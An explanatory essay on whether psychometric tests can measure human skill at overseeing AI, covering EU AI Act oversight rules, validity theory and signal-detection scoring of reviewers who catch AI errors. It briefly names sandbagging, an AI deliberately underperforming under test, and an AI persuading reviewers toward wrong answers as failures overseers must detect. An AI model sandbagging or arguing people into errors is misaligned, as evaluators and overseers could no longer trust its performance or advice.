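# Can psychometric tests measure how well people oversee AI?

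## What is human oversight of AI, and what would it mean to measure someone's skill at it?

Human oversight of AI is the work of watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist at a hospital where software drafts the radiology reports might open forty drafts in a morning, all fluent and in the right format. Thirty-seven are correct. Of the other three, one puts a fracture on the wrong side, one repeats a measurement from last year's scan, and one leaves out a small bleed that is visible on the image. The radiologist has to find and fix those three, preferably without rewriting the thirty-seven correct ones.

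Checking of this kind can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology that drafts clinical notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers still miss some errors, and omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page.

Figures like these describe reviewers as a group. They do not show whether some people catch nearly everything while others catch half, or whether the same people would do best next month with different reports. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds and evaluates tests of people's abilities and traits, studies such differences. Its tools work reasonably well for reading ability. It is an open question whether they would work for "oversight competence", a proposed attribute that makes a person good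 at detecting and correcting AI failures, and which may not exist.

### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of oversight that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate on this view, an organisation has to give someone the role and train them for it.

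The framework separates oversight from the task that the AI helps with. A radiologist does the task when using the software to get through scans faster, and oversees the software when checking its draft for mistakes and overriding it. One person can hold both roles within a minute, but many users hold only one. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, gives the example of patients who use a mental health chatbot. They operate the system but are not its oversight personnel.

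This distinction matters for measurement. Someone who approves all forty drafts unread would look excellent on a measure of productive AI use, because they very quickly hand in work that is 92.5% correct, but their oversight is worthless, since all three errors went through. A reviewer who rejects every draft catches the three errors but throws away thirty-seven good reports. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to succeed: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and "synergy", where the person corrects what is wrong and trusts what is right, to the point where the pair outperforms either alone. A test of error detection and a test of synergy could rank the same reviewers differently.

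The framework also covers slower oversight, such as a designer watching for a gradual decline in a system's accuracy over many cases, or a compliance officer ordering retraining based on patient reports. Individual skill is easiest to test in real-time oversight, where one person has to make a decision about a single output or conversation.

The most familiar real-time task is catching errors, where the reviewer either flags a wrong output or lets it pass. Resisting a wrong but persuasive argument is different because the AI responds to the reviewer. A reviewer may begin with the correct diagnosis, hear a confident and well-organised case for another one, and give way. Detecting sandbagging, where an AI system deliberately performs below its ability when tested, is stranger because the evaluator may see only a mediocre score, which could equally come from a system performing at its full ability.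 The evaluator has to notice a gap between what the system did and what it could have done, which is hard in the same way as spotting an omission.

Overseers also make judgments about fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions and no decision can satisfy all of them at once, which makes these judgments hard to score. It is easier to score whether overseers catch planted errors, which are known mistakes that researchers insert into AI output, because the researchers know the correct answers.

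### Why anyone wants a measure

Much of the pressure comes from European law. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 26 requires deployers (the organisations that use these systems) to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

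Article 14 is mostly about the system, not the choice of person. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The phrase about competence, training and authority also appears there, in a rule that two such people must separately verify a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Neither article includes a test, score or pass mark.

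Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces, did not change Article 14 or Article 26, but it delayed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The dates moved partly because the technical standards are late, according to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

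The same regulation also softened Article 4, which used to oblige firms to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Firms must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence, though the law does not specify how much competence is necessary. The Commission's guidelines on the Act, which must now cover Article 26, may partly clarify this.

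*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes teams that improvise by pointing to an organisational chart as evidence of competent oversight. Langer and colleagues' paper on compliance testing describes options ranging from checklists to direct observation. A checklist might record whether the overseer has had adequate training or has heard about over-reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong. Checklists are cheap, but a firm could tick every box while its overseers miss most errors. With direct observation, researchers would watch real overseers at work for a set period and count how often they detect bad outputs and override them accurately. This is much closer to what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not carry over to another workplace.

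Observation of that kind assesses the person, the screen, the workload and the AI system together. A psychometric test is meant to measure something about the person alone that carries over to other settings. Employers could use such a measure to choose among applicants, as could AI developers who need people to check model outputs or supervise coding agents. A dependable score could also show whether a training course had improved anyone's skill. These uses do not all need the same evidence. Refusing someone a job because of a score requires stronger evidence than picking out the weakest tenth of a class for extra practice.

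### The vocabulary of testing

A driving examiner can't see driving ability directly, so they infer it from how a person parks, merges and brakes. A *construct* is an attribute, such as driving ability, that we can only infer from behaviour. A *latent trait* is a construct represented in a statistical model as a hidden quantity. Each person has more or less of it, and having more raises the chance of doing well across many situations. An *item* is the smallest scored piece of a test, such as one parallel park in a driving test, or one AI-written report that the candidate must approve or flag in an oversight test.

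A model can include a latent trait that does not exist. For example, people who park neatly may be no better than anyone else at spotting a cyclist. Evidence on whether a trait is real comes largely from *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores go together. A correlation of 1 means the scores follow a rising straight line exactly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative correlation means high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two sets have in common, so a correlation of .5 means they share a quarter of their variation, not half.

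*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not measurement error:

reliability = variance from real differences ÷ (variance from real differences + variance from error)

If candidates' scores have a variance of 100, and 80 of that comes from real differences in driving, reliability is .80. The other 20 comes from things like an easy route, a lenient examiner or a lucky gap in traffic. The radiologist's morning would make an unreliable test because it contains only three errors, so one lucky or unlucky moment changes the detection score by a third.

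*Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of test scores, although theorists dispute that definition. A written quiz on road signs might be highly reliable, ranking people in the same order every time, yet reveal little about who can drive. The quiz may still be valid as a measure of knowing the signs, but the further claim that high scorers are safe on the road needs its own support. To check that claim, researchers need a *criterion*, the real-world outcome that a test is meant to predict. For drivers, it could be crashes in the first two years. For overseers, it would be errors caught on the job, which is hard to measure because a missed error often leaves no trace unless someone planted it.

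*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, distinguishes self-report from performance. A *self-report* questionnaire asks people to judge their own capability, while a *performance test* has them answer questions or complete tasks with scorable outcomes. For driving, a questionnaire item might ask whether you agree that "I am a careful driver", while a road test would measure performance.

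An experiment on programmers suggests how far the two can diverge in oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks visibly fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had.

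Dissanayake and colleagues therefore separate perceived oversight (how vigilant people feel), behavioural oversight (what checking they visibly do) and effective oversight (whether they find and resolve the problem). A questionnaire can measure perceived oversight, and a log of clicks and test runs can measure behavioural oversight. Only a task with a known answer can measure effective oversight, which is what matters to the radiologist's patients. A study of 36 people on one kind of task cannot establish how large the gap is in general, but the result is enough to cast doubt on using confidence as a measure of skill.

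### Four views of what a test would find

Oversight competence may be a single attribute. If so, people who are good at catching errors in code would also tend to be good at resisting bad arguments and noticing when a system is underperforming on purpose. Scores on these tasks would correlate clearly, even among people with equal knowledge of the subject matter. A general certificate for AI overseers makes sense only if something like this is true.

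Skill at overseeing AI may instead be several separate skills. Verí sorts existing measures into knowledge and use of AI, checking of claims, calibration of reliance, and operational control of AI agents, and warns against treating these as one continuum without evidence. Someone may know a great deal about AI and still rely on it badly. The sorting is one author's reading of what the measures contain, so it gives a reason to measure the areas separately but does not show that they are separate in people. Verí also found no validated test, among the publications reviewed, that covers the full set of skills needed to supervise an agent. If the skills are separate, an employer needs a score for each, because an average could hide a serious weakness.

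Another view is that oversight competence is just domain expertise. On this view, a radiologist catches a bleed that a report missed because she can read the scan, whether software or a person wrote the report. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the overseer's role typically goes to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. The second role suggests that oversight takes more than subject knowledge, but a job description is weak evidence about skill. It would be stronger evidence if people with equal domain knowledge still differed consistently in how well they oversee AI. If they do not, existing examinations in radiology, law or programming already measure oversight competence, and a new test would add nothing.

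Finally, good oversight may depend mostly on the work setting rather than the person. Gaube and colleagues list preconditions that individual talent can't supply: the relevant information has to reach the overseer in time, and an intervention has to be available and affordable. They also mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output. Even the will to check seems to vary with circumstances. One of the twelve AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment knew when they were not checking, and called it "more of a discipline problem". Such a person might do very well in a test, with an examiner watching and nothing else to do, and then approve forty reports without checking them on a busy Friday. If the setting matters that much, a hospital that wants fewer errors would do better to give its radiologists more time per report than to test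 them.

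## When would a test of oversight skill count as valid?

Suppose the hospital tests its radiologists by having each check the same forty AI-drafted reports, ten of which contain a planted error. One radiologist catches eight errors and another catches five. The hospital wants to conclude that the first radiologist is better at overseeing AI, but that claim goes well beyond catching three more errors on one afternoon. Psychologists have debated for about seventy years what would justify such a conclusion, and the main positions require different evidence.

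### What a theory of oversight would have to predict

The oldest way to validate a test is to correlate its scores with a criterion. An employer can compare scores on a typing test with how fast people type at work. This only works if the criterion is trustworthy. It is doubtful that oversight has such a criterion, because errors missed on the job are hard to count and a supervisor's rating may mostly reflect how careful someone looks. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out what testers can do when no available criterion is adequate.

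Cronbach and Meehl proposed defining a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a system of expected relations that tie the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. At least some of the relations must involve observations. They illustrate this with an invented test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

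An oversight test would need a network of this kind, preferably written down before anyone collects data. It might include the following predictions:

- High scorers catch more planted errors during ordinary shifts than low scorers with the same radiology knowledge.
- They override the AI more often when it is wrong, but not when it is right.
- Their scores have little to do with typing speed or with how much they like new technology.
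- If the attribute is general, those who also write software catch more defects in AI-written code.

Repeated failures would count against the claim that the test measures oversight competence. Successes would support the claim but not prove it, because, according to Cronbach and Meehl, a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

People also have to agree on the network. One hospital might use "oversight" to mean catching errors, while another also expects overseers to leave correct drafts alone. Given the same data, the first hospital could then conclude that the test works and the second that it does not.

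Cronbach and Meehl were wary of declaring a test simply valid or invalid, and preferred to estimate how much of the score reflects the construct. Their example is creativity, defined as independent of knowledge, but the same arithmetic applies to oversight. Suppose we define oversight competence as separate from radiology knowledge, and scores on the oversight test correlate .40 with a knowledge exam. Squaring .40 gives .16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to the construct. If scores also correlate .60 with errors caught on audited shifts, squaring .60 gives a tentative lower bound of 36% for the construct's share, which would then lie between 36% and 84%. The lower bound is tentative because catching errors on those shifts also depends on things other than oversight competence, and the test might be measuring those.

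Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that researchers often use the term "construct validity" but rarely follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify it, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Telling a skill from a test format

Two tests can correlate because they measure the same skill or because they have the same format. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of an attribute and a procedure for measuring it. They ask for *convergent* evidence, meaning that different methods of measuring one attribute agree, and *discriminant* evidence, meaning that measures of different attributes do not agree too closely. Collecting both kinds of evidence requires measuring at least two attributes with at least two methods.

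In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have captured mostly a general impression of each child rather than specific traits.

Researchers could measure two oversight skills, error catching and resistance to persuasion, each with a questionnaire and a task. In the error task, people look for errors planted in reports. In the persuasion task, an AI argues for wrong answers, and the score is how often the person keeps the right one. The table gives three invented sets of correlations for the six pairs of measures, assuming each measure has a reliability of .80.

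| Pair of measures | Shared by the pair | Two skills | Method effects only | One general attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error catching: questionnaire and task | Skill | .55 | .12 | .58 |
| Resistance: questionnaire and task | Skill | .50 | .10 | .56 |
| Both skills by questionnaire | Method | .30 | .65 | .62 |
| Both skills by task | Method | .25 | .50 | .60 |
| Error catching by questionnaire, resistance by task | Neither | .15 | .11 | .55 |
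| Error catching by task, resistance by questionnaire | Neither | .15 | .10 | .54 |

In the "two skills" column, measures of the same skill that use different methods correlate clearly more highly than measures that share only a method or share neither. Campbell and Fiske look for this pattern. They also require the skills to relate to one another in the same way whichever methods are used, but that requirement tests very little with only two skills. Adding a third, such as noticing sandbagging, would make it a meaningful check.

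In the "method effects only" column, by contrast, people who call themselves vigilant on one questionnaire do so on the other, and people who do well on one task do well on the other, but scores on the error-catching questionnaire barely predict how well people catch errors. Researchers who had run only the tasks might mistake the .50 correlation between them for evidence of a general oversight skill. Response bias could produce the same correlation, because a person strongly inclined to object will flag many wrong reports and reject many wrong arguments without being able to tell right from wrong in either case. Campbell and Fiske found a similar problem in a study of attitudes to authority, where attitudes to one's father and one's boss correlated .64 in interviews, but no more than .19 when researchers measured one by interview and the other by checklist.

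Low agreement between questionnaire and task might also mean that people judge their own vigilance poorly. A fairer design would compare two measures of performance, such as a timed test and a count of planted errors caught during normal work. Random error also limits the correlation between two measures to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With both reliabilities at .80 the limit is .80, but if one measure were a short task with a reliability of only .40, the correlation would be about .57 even if the underlying skills matched perfectly.

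Results that fit the "one general attribute" column could reflect a single oversight competence, but the general attribute might instead be intelligence or subject knowledge. An early test of social intelligence had this problem. In a 1936 study by R. L. Thorndike, three of its subtests correlated .23 to .31 with one another, while each correlated .31 to .48 with a subtest of the same type from a test of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske call it the classic case of a test invalidated by correlating too highly with a test of something else. To show that an oversight test doesn't have the same problem, researchers would have to give the same people tests of reasoning and domain knowledge and find that the oversight measures correlate more strongly with each other than with those tests.

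### What a score leaves out and what leaks into it

By the 1980s, testers were used to distinguishing between content, predictive and construct validity. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that construct validity is the only type and that the others are kinds of evidence for it. On this view, validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself, so the same test could support a sound conclusion about radiologists and an unsound one about programmers.

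In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick identifies two main threats to validity. *Construct under-representation* means that the test misses important parts of the construct. A test made up only of wrong numbers and swapped sides would under-represent oversight because it would include no omissions, persuasive arguments or systems that hide what they can do. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Some of these reasons make the test too hard for certain people. For example, a clumsy interface or dense English would lower the scores of people who might oversee very well in their own language and on their own software.

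Other flaws make the test too easy. If the test writers plant errors that are cruder than the AI's real ones, candidates can learn to spot errors that look planted. If candidates may use an AI during the test, they can hand in its answer as their own. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes such copying as an unusually powerful source of irrelevant easiness, because an AI, unlike a calculator or an open book, can do the whole task.

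Whether a source of variation is irrelevant depends on the claim the score is meant to support. In Messick's example, a test of subject knowledge demands a lot of reading. Reading skill contaminates the score as a measure of knowledge, but it belongs in the score if the aim is only to predict performance in a job that also requires reading. The same applies to radiology knowledge in an oversight test. A hospital that wants to know who will catch errors in its radiology reports should want the score to reflect knowledge of anatomy, but a certification body that wants to call someone a good overseer of AI in general should treat that knowledge as contamination. Much of the disagreement over whether oversight is "really" expertise arises because people have different claims in mind.

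Messick lists six aspects of validity that a full case should address. For an oversight test they would come to something like this:

- *Content*: the errors represent those that matter in the job.
- *Substantive*: candidates really check the report against the scan, and do not guess from the style of the prose. Researchers could ask them to think aloud or record their eye movements.
- *Structural*: the way the test combines points fits the way the skill works.
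- *Generalisability*: scores hold up across other tasks, occasions, markers and groups of people.
- *External*: correlations with other measures come out high and low where the theory implies they should.
- *Consequential*: the effects of using the test, intended or not, do not stem from flaws in the test.

In Messick's account of the consequential aspect of validity, an adverse effect does not by itself make a test invalid. Suppose a test leads a hospital to reassign many of its older radiologists. The hospital has to find out why they scored lower. If the cause was small print on the screen, that counts against the test's validity. If the older radiologists really are worse at catching errors, the hospital has a policy problem that better measurement will not solve.

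### From forty reports to a staffing decision

Messick's scheme is so comprehensive that it is hard to know when to stop collecting evidence. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a more practical approach, in which you state exactly what you want to conclude from the scores and what you will do with them, then check each inference. More ambitious claims need more support. Peh and colleagues summarise the inferences as going from performance to score, from score to similar tasks, from similar tasks to the real domain, and from there to a decision.

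A hospital might let radiologists sign off AI drafts alone only if they catch at least seven of ten errors planted in a set of forty reports. *Scoring* turns what a radiologist did into a number. It assumes that the answer key is right and that a vague note such as "check this one" is marked the same way for everyone. *Generalisation* uses the score on these forty reports to estimate how the radiologist would score across all the reports the hospital might have used. With only ten errors, someone who scored six today could easily score eight on another set.

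The *extrapolation* step assumes that people who do well on the test will also do well in ordinary work. This is probably the weakest step for oversight, because people who check carefully in front of an examiner may not do so on a busy shift, and errors may be much rarer at work than in the test. The *decision* step assumes that seven is a sensible cut-off and that stopping people who score below it from working alone does more good than harm. Excellent evidence on scoring would not make up for a poor argument for extrapolation, but a hospital that only wants to find out which kinds of error its staff should practise catching can skip most of that argument.

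### Does the attribute have to exist?

Kane's approach leaves open whether oversight competence exists. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) consider that the central question in *The Concept of Validity*. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions, since temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise or fall. On this account, correlations with other attributes can't establish validity, and researchers have to study how the attribute produces the scores.

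Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh had taken a less settled position in an earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*. There they call a test valid if the statement "scores on this test measure this attribute" is true, and then ask what "measure" means. On the strictest theory, which requires numbers to preserve observed relations between people, almost no psychological test measures anything. If the attribute is simply a person's average score over many repetitions of the test, every test is valid, but only as a measure of that average. They concluded, to their surprise, that choosing between such theories involves values, as Messick had said of validity. The 2004 definition avoids much of this difficulty by requiring that the attribute cause the scores.

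Under this account, validating an oversight test requires explaining what happens in a person's head between seeing the draft and flagging an error. Perhaps some people form their own reading of the scan before comparing it with the draft, and those who are better at this catch more errors. Researchers could test that by hiding the draft until the radiologist has looked at the scan. If low scorers then catch as many errors as high scorers, they were already able to form an independent reading, and the original scores reflected the order in which people looked at the scan and the draft.

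Kane and Borsboom come apart over tests that predict well for no single reason. Suppose the hospital's test has two halves, one on anatomy and one on patience with dull material, and that the halves are uncorrelated. Each correlates .40 with errors caught at work. If both halves are on the same scale, the correlation of their sum with the criterion is

(r₁ + r₂) ÷ √(2 + 2r₁₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each half with the criterion and r₁₂ is the correlation between the halves. This comes to .80 ÷ √2, or about .57, which is much better than either half alone. If the halves had correlated .60, as they might if one attribute lay behind both, the sum would have reached only .45. The less the parts of this test have in common, the better it predicts.

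Kane's approach would let the hospital defend using such a test, provided that it claims only that high scorers will catch more errors in these reports and has evidence for each step of its argument. Borsboom's definition would not count the test as a valid measure of oversight competence, because no such attribute produces the scores. He and his colleagues could still accept it as a useful predictor, so the dispute is partly about how to use the word "valid", but it also matters in practice when the hospital buys a new AI system. If the hospital knows what causes good scores, it can work out whether the same ability will matter with the new system, but if it knows only that scores predicted error-catching with the old one, it has to collect the evidence again.

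Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, thinks that testers have forced two incompatible concerns into the word "validity", and wants them to make separate cases for what scores mean and for how people use them. Shepard (2016), in *Validity Reprise and Progress*, replies to Borsboom and colleagues that a simple definition is not necessarily a wise one. She reads their main argument as a call for strong theories of how examinees arrive at their answers, which is compatible with Messick's view, since he also wanted evidence on response processes. Cizek's split seems the most useful for oversight, because an employer may have a good case for what the scores mean and none for how it uses them, or the reverse.

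### A cause of the scores, or a sum of them

Borsboom's definition fits what psychometricians call a *reflective* construct, where the attribute causes the scores. Anxiety makes people sweat, worry and sleep badly, so these signs tend to go together, and a tester can swap one for another without changing what the test measures. In a *formative* construct, researchers define the attribute by combining the scores. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases someone's status because income is part of the definition. The parts need not correlate, and leaving one out changes what the total means.

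There is a reasonable case that oversight competence is reflective, meaning that an underlying trait causes people's scores. That trait might be a habit of looking for independent evidence before accepting an output. A radiologist with this habit studies the scan before reading the draft, and a programmer with it writes a test that the code could fail. Such people also check the facts behind a persuasive argument, and when an AI gets a mediocre test result, they try another way of drawing out its ability. If people differ in this habit and carry it from task to task, their scores on different tasks will rise and fall together. The idea could also be proved wrong. Borsboom and colleagues explain in *Validity and Truth* that models with one latent trait imply that the scores are unrelated among people who have the same amount of the trait. If equally evidence-seeking people still differ consistently,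 for example with programmers ahead on all the code items, then something else is affecting the scores.

On the formative view, "competent overseer" is a label for someone who has enough of several qualities the job requires. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, is in effect a list of things an overseer may need to do. Lawmakers did not derive the list from a theory of the mind, and there is no obvious reason why someone who interprets output well should also be willing to halt a system that colleagues depend on. Even within one task, people can fail for different reasons, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did.

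A formative total requires someone to choose the weights. Suppose Anna scores 90 on error catching and 30 on resistance to persuasion, while Ben scores 60 on both. With equal weights they tie at 60. Doubling the weight of error catching puts Anna ahead by 70 to 60, and doubling the weight of resistance puts Ben ahead by 60 to 50. The right weights depend on what the job demands and which failures do the most harm, not on any further fact about Anna or Ben. The employer might also decide against a total. Messick points out that a total lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, and mentions minimum scores on each part as an alternative. A minimum of 50 on each would pass Ben and fail Anna.

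The safer starting assumption is that oversight skill as a whole is formative, while narrower parts, such as catching errors in radiology drafts, are reflective. Researchers then need evidence only for each part, whereas to claim a single oversight competence they would need evidence that very different tasks share a cause. Correlations alone won't show this, since the parts of a formative construct may also correlate, as income and education do. Cronbach and Meehl considered it more informative to intervene and then retest people. Researchers could train programmers to seek independent evidence when reviewing AI-written code, and then measure how well they resist wrong medical or legal arguments that the course didn't cover. Resistance should also improve if a general habit underlies both skills and the training strengthens it, but only the code scores should rise if the skills are separate.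 The total score would rise in both cases, so the researchers would have to report the parts separately.

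## How is catching AI errors turned into a score?

An oversight test records whether a person flags or accepts each AI output, and an examiner has to turn those decisions into a score. Suppose Carla and David each check the same 100 AI outputs, 20 of which contain an error. Both catch 16 of the errors, but Carla also wrongly flags 8 of the 80 good outputs, while David wrongly flags 40. If the examiner counts only errors caught, both score 80%, and someone who flags every output scores 100%.

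Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, separates Carla, who gets 88 right, from David, who gets only 56. But a reviewer who approves everything unread still scores 80. Accuracy can also give very different reviewers the same score. Elif misses 10 of the 20 errors and Carla misses only 4, but both score 88 because Elif wrongly flags just 2 good outputs.

### Separating skill from suspicion

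Signal detection theory deals with this problem by splitting performance into two numbers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that it applies wherever people have to tell two types of stimuli apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

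The theory supposes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct statements look odd. The reviewer flags everything that looks worse than some threshold. *Sensitivity* (d') is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. *Response bias* (c) is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them:

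d' = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Z(.5) is 0, Z(.8) is 0.84 and Z(.1) is −1.28. Carla's hit rate is 16/20, or .8, and her false alarm rate is 8/80, or .1. Her sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and her response bias is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28), or 0.22. David has the same hit rate but a false alarm rate of .5, so his sensitivity is only 0.84.

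| | Carla | David | Elif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 20) | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Good outputs wrongly flagged (of 80) | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 56% | 88% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.12 | 0.84 | 1.96 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.22 | −0.42 | 0.98 |

A positive response bias here means reluctance to flag. Elif can tell wrong outputs from right ones almost as well as Carla, but she wants much more evidence before she objects. Her employer might fix that by telling her to flag more. David objects readily but is much worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, so he probably needs training in the subject or in how to check. Peh and colleagues also use signal detection to score checking tasks. They mix errors with true but surprising statements, so a candidate who flags whatever looks odd will raise false alarms.

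*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why sensitivity and response bias should be reported separately. In its experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A hit meant finding a theme that was there, not catching an AI error. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the ways of presenting the AI's help. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present; their response bias was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict their response bias.

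If this carries over to error checking, a reviewer's response bias depends partly on the interface they use. An employer that tests candidates on one interface can't assume they will be as ready to object when they work on another.

The scoring formulas assume that a reviewer's impressions of wrong outputs vary as much as their impressions of right ones. This may be false if errors range from glaring to subtle, and d' can then change when a reviewer merely becomes more cautious. Examiners can check the assumption by asking for a confidence rating with every decision, which shows how hits and false alarms trade off at several thresholds.

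The other problem is that Z(1) is infinite, so a radiologist who catches all ten errors in a set of forty reports has no finite sensitivity. A common remedy adds half a case to each count. If she also raised three false alarms, her hit rate becomes 10.5/11, her false alarm rate becomes 3.5/31, and her sensitivity is 2.9. If she had missed one error, it would have been 2.3. The remedy also gives a radiologist who flags nothing a sensitivity of 0.45 instead of zero, because the test has fewer errors than good reports. An examiner who ranked people by d' alone would have to check for such records.

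### When only 2% of outputs are wrong

Carla now moves to a job where the AI is better and only 2% of its outputs contain an error. Assume that she stays just as alert, although people may miss more when errors are rare. Among 1,000 outputs there are 20 errors, and she catches 16. There are also 980 good outputs, and she wrongly flags 98 of them. Only 16 of her 114 flags are right, or 14%, compared with 16 out of 24, or 67%, in the original test. In general,

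share of flags that are right = (p × H) ÷ [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

where p is the error rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. David's share would be 3%. Carla's accuracy would be about 90%, well below the 98% of a colleague who accepts everything.

Carla's skill hasn't changed, but colleagues who find that six out of seven of her flags are mistaken may stop acting on them. She could flag less often, but at her level of sensitivity, she would catch just under 40% of the errors if she flagged rarely enough for half of her flags to be right.

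Whether she should do that depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Under the same assumptions as before, the response bias that minimises expected harm is

best c = ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a miss)] ÷ d'

At a 20% error rate, Carla's bias of 0.22 is ideal if a miss does about 2.5 times as much harm as a false alarm, but at a 2% error rate the miss would have to do about 31 times as much harm. A ratio of 31 seems reasonable for a missed bleed on a brain scan but not for a misspelt street name. So an examiner needs to know a job's error rate and stakes to judge whether a response bias is good or bad, but can rank people by sensitivity without knowing where they will work.

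### Asking for an answer before showing the advice

A record of flags can't show what the reviewer would have thought without the AI. David may have missed four errors because he trusted the AI over his own correct view, or because he never knew the right answers. A rival approach, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose, makes people answer first, then shows them the AI's advice and lets them revise. It yields two scores:

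correct switching = times the person adopted the AI's right answer ÷ times the person began wrong and the AI was right

correct refusal = times the person kept their right answer ÷ times the person began right and the AI was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call these "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". They leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

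In their experiment, 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the reviews were chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Without explanations from the AI, correct switching was 29.6% and correct refusal was 71.9%. People therefore kept their own answer about as often when the AI's advice was right (70.4%) as when it was wrong (71.9%). The correct refusal rate is thus little evidence that they could recognise wrong advice, though the researchers took it as a sign that they could. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, correct switching rose to 38.9% and correct refusal hardly moved, at 69.5%, so that group distinguished right advice from wrong slightly better.

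Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, connect this approach to signal detection. They treat following correct advice as the hit and following wrong advice as the false alarm, so a positive response bias now means reluctance to take advice. In the terms of the two scores above,

d' = Z(correct switching) + Z(correct refusal)

For the hotel reviews, this gives a sensitivity of about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they make it hard to interpret the 71.9% as a sign of skill.

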